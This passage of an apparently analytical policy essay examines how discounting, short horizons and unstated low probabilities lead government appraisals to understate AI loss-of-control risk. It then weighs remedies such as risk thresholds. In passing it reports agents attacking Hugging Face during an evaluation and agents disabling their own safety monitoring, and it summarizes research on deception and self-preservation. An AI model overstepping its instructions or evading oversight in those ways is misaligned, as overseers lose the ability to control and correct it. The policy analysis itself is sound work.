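| Choice | Share of the benefit that remains |
|---|---|
| Discount at 1.5% | 84% |
| Discount at 3.5% | 66% |
| Put the chance of extinction at 0.1% instead of 1% | 10% |
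| Count only people in Britain | 0.8% |
| Stop the calculation after ten years | Nothing |
| Give the harm no monetary value | Nothing |

Cutting the assumed probability of a harm by a factor of ten has the same effect as moving the harm 67 years further away at a 3.5 percent discount rate. An official can make that cut without any calculation, by describing the risk as speculative. The low probability might be right, but if nobody wrote it down, readers can't check it as they could a published discount rate. An unstated low probability may have influenced all three governments, whose benefit tables and definitions give no figure for it.

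National appraisals normally count only the country's own residents, which makes little difference for most policies. For extinction, it leaves out more than 99 percent of the deaths for a country the size of Britain. Even so, the rough calculation above, which counted only British lives, gave a very low threshold. Leaving out future generations matters most when ρ is zero, because people alive today would then bear only about 4 percent of the loss from an immediate extinction.

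Fixing only one of these omissions would not have been enough. Britain's assessment covered ten years, so a lower discount rate would still have given no weight to a harm in year 12. A longer horizon would have changed nothing unless the harm had also been given a monetary value.

### How soon could the harm begin?

The British assessment noted in 2023 that experts' forecasts for artificial general intelligence varied widely. In 2025, the California committee quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it might be "a few thousand days" away. Expected timelines have since shortened further. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

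If a harm begins in two years, discounting for that delay leaves 94 percent of its value at an annual rate of 3 percent and 87 percent at 7 percent. If it begins in eight years, the figures are 79 and 58 percent. A permanent loss of control might come decades after general AI arrives, or never. But someone who believes these forecasts for the arrival of general AI can't dismiss the danger as remote.

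That year's incidents also bear on timing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

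Neither incident caused a lasting loss of control. Both are closer to what Stix and colleagues call "deviation", the mildest of their categories. They bear on onset, because they are good evidence that AI agents already exceed their instructions in ways that affect real systems. But they are weak evidence about whether people could recover from something worse, so they hardly bear on λ, the yearly chance that an entrenched harm ends.

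Which omission matters most depends on how early the loss begins. Suppose a permanent loss of constant annual size begins in year 5 of a ten-year appraisal with a 3.5 percent discount rate. Discounting to the onset removes 16 percent of the loss's value. The ten-year limit then removes 84 percent of what is left, because the appraisal counts only the first five years of the loss.

The discount rate still determines how much the later years of the harm count. But prevention may be worthwhile even without them, since the earlier example of a policy against a permanent harm in year 10 had a break-even discount rate of about 16.5 percent.

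### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

An official could accept all this and still think the evidence for the risk is too weak to act on. Uuk and colleagues provide the most careful evidence for that view. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole property, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment.

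They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or repeating patterns in response to an artificial prompt. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, which includes knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. No study scored highly on whether its findings would hold in the real world.

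The evidence probably looks stronger than it is, because striking demonstrations attract more attention than studies that find nothing. Other limits have the opposite effect. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently. Researchers also can't responsibly test some of the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions, so good evidence might not appear before a disaster. The 2026 incidents partly fill this gap because the agents affected real systems, although the Hugging Face break-in began as an evaluation.

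Uuk and colleagues state that "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence for a risk, not its probability, but an official could easily read the phrase as meaning that the risk is tiny. Suppose the evidence is too poor to tell whether the chance of losing control is 0.1 or 2 percent, and the two seem equally likely. The official should use the average, 1.05 percent. Choosing 0.1 percent because nobody has proved the higher figure would cut the estimated value of prevention by about nine-tenths.

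The review also covers only AI systems that actively resist control. It leaves out cases where people gradually hand over decisions because the systems seem reliable or because competitors are doing the same. Its findings therefore give no reason to think entrenchment is more or less likely.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the resulting choice as an "evidence dilemma", a term from Bengio's 2025 safety report. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprepared. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady spending on more realistic tests and warn regulators against diverting resources from better-established risks. This advice is reasonable if testing is cheap and there is time to respond to the danger, but it is less helpful to a government that must decide this year whether to allow a particular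 system.

### Short-sightedness in politics and business

Politicians may neglect distant harms even when official discount rates are low. Suppose a minister has an even chance of losing office every four years and cares only about results that arrive before leaving. The chance of still being in office falls by about 17 percent a year, so the minister in effect discounts future results at that rate. The policy with a break-even rate of 16.5 percent would narrowly fail at the minister's rate, though it would easily pass at the Treasury's.

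An early onset gives such a minister more reason to act, but voters can't easily see when prevention has succeeded. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American presidential election results with spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. AI safety policy has the same problem, because a government can't show voters a disaster it prevented.

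The median answer in Frederick's survey implied that people discount future lives by about 1.2 percent a year, so a death ten years away counts 89 percent as much as a death today. Voters' difficulty in judging prevention explains political neglect better than impatience does.

Companies have a further reason to neglect these risks, because they bear only part of the harm. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most 1 percent of that. Even shareholders who did not discount the future would therefore spend too little on safety. Competition makes this worse. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology warns that AI suppliers may cut back on testing to enter a market first, and that price competition leaves little profit in further testing. Its example is a recruitment tool withdrawn after release. That is very different from a race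 to build superhuman AI, but the incentive is similar.

Industry pressure can also weaken a law before it passes. To meet opponents' concerns, California's legislators dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million, so the new maximum is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's yearly revenue.

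Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that short-sightedness could itself cause a permanent loss of control. AI systems that select information to attract attention would push governments towards visible crises. Governments would then delegate more decisions to AI and lose the expertise they need to challenge it. The model's main equation is

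C next year = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U),

where C is people's capacity to challenge AI decisions, D is the share of decisions they delegate, and U is 1 if their capacity goes unused that year and 0 if they use it. Sahoo assumes the 8 and 9 percent losses on the basis of studies of outsourcing, skill loss and organisational memory. With these values, recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years. With losses of 3 and 2 percent it takes 40 to 50 years, and with losses of 15 percent each it takes 8 to 12.

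Every scenario in Sahoo's model ends in irreversible decline because the equation contains nothing that could make capacity (C) rise. Capacity that shrinks by some percentage every year and never grows must eventually fall below any threshold. Sahoo treats the shared outcome as a sign that the result is robust, but the model assumes the irreversibility it appears to demonstrate. The timing of the decline also depends on how governments behave. After 15 years, 6 percent of their capacity remains if they delegate everything and never use it, compared with 54 percent if they delegate half their decisions and keep using it.

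The paper's historical check is not reassuring either. It puts American federal spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86 percent of all federal spending. The government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share would be around 5 percent. The model is best read as a precise statement of a worry. Even if its timing were right, discounting at 3 percent a year would leave the harm with 55 to 64 percent of the value it would have at onset.

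### Would the proposed remedies work?

Lower or declining discount rates would add the most weight to harms that begin late or last a long time. For a single loss in the near future, the change is small. Britain's cut from 3.5 to 3 percent raises the present value of a loss in year 10 by 5 percent.

The case against lower discount rates is that they apply to every long-lived project, so they would also favour railways, dams and perhaps faster AI development, if its benefits last. Taxpayers might then give up more now for projects that benefit richer people later. Even with lower rates, all three decisions described above would have left out loss of control.

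Governments could instead require officials to report irreversible effects. For each effect, officials would state when the harm would probably start, how long it might last and who would suffer it. Where they couldn't estimate the benefit of prevention, they would calculate how much the policy must reduce the risk to justify its cost, as in the British example of 1 in 270,000. This requirement would have forced the European Commission to consider whether its list was complete, and it would make hidden judgements about probability easier to challenge.

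Reporting may not change anything, though. Britain's assessment named existential risk, but this didn't affect its totals. A very low break-even figure could also justify almost any policy if nobody asks whether the policy works. Opponents of regulation could point to irreversible effects of delay, such as deaths that earlier AI cures would have prevented. A reporting rule takes little enough work to be worth trying, but officials would need to apply it to delay as well as to development.

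Risk thresholds would replace the comparison of costs and benefits with a limit, for example that no developer may run more than a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an irreversible loss of control. Applying the limit requires neither a discount rate nor an estimate of how much future losses are worth. SB 53 contains a weak version, in which companies choose their own thresholds and explain how they apply them, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to choose a lenient one.

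Even a strict limit for each company might allow too much risk overall. If ten developers each ran an independent risk of 0.1 percent a year, the combined risk would be about 1 percent a year and 18 percent over 20 years. Limits also don't account for cost. A company could have to spend billions to cut its risk from 0.11 to 0.09 percent, but wouldn't have to reduce it further even if doing so were cheap. The most serious difficulty is that a regulator can't verify a probability of 0.1 percent, because no study in Uuk and colleagues' review scores highly on real-world relevance. The regulator could enforce rules about what a system may do or access, but it would then have to judge how well those rules track the risk.

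The last group of proposals would give future people a representative. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies consider the long term and recommend changes but can't overturn their decisions. For AI, Sahoo proposes a stronger measure, constitutionally protected prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change. In the model, such separate funding delays the point of no return from about 18 years to 38.

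Bodies that represent future generations are easy to ignore or abolish if they have little power. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and never replaced its first commissioner, whose term ended in 2006. Giving such bodies more power raises a democratic objection, because future people can't correct a representative who misjudges their interests. It also isn't clear what a representative should ask for on AI, since future generations could lose from either a reckless launch or an unnecessary ban. A protected budget might keep funding useless programmes, a drawback that Sahoo accepts. If changing the budget's purpose required a supermajority, one generation's view of safety would also become hard to reverse.
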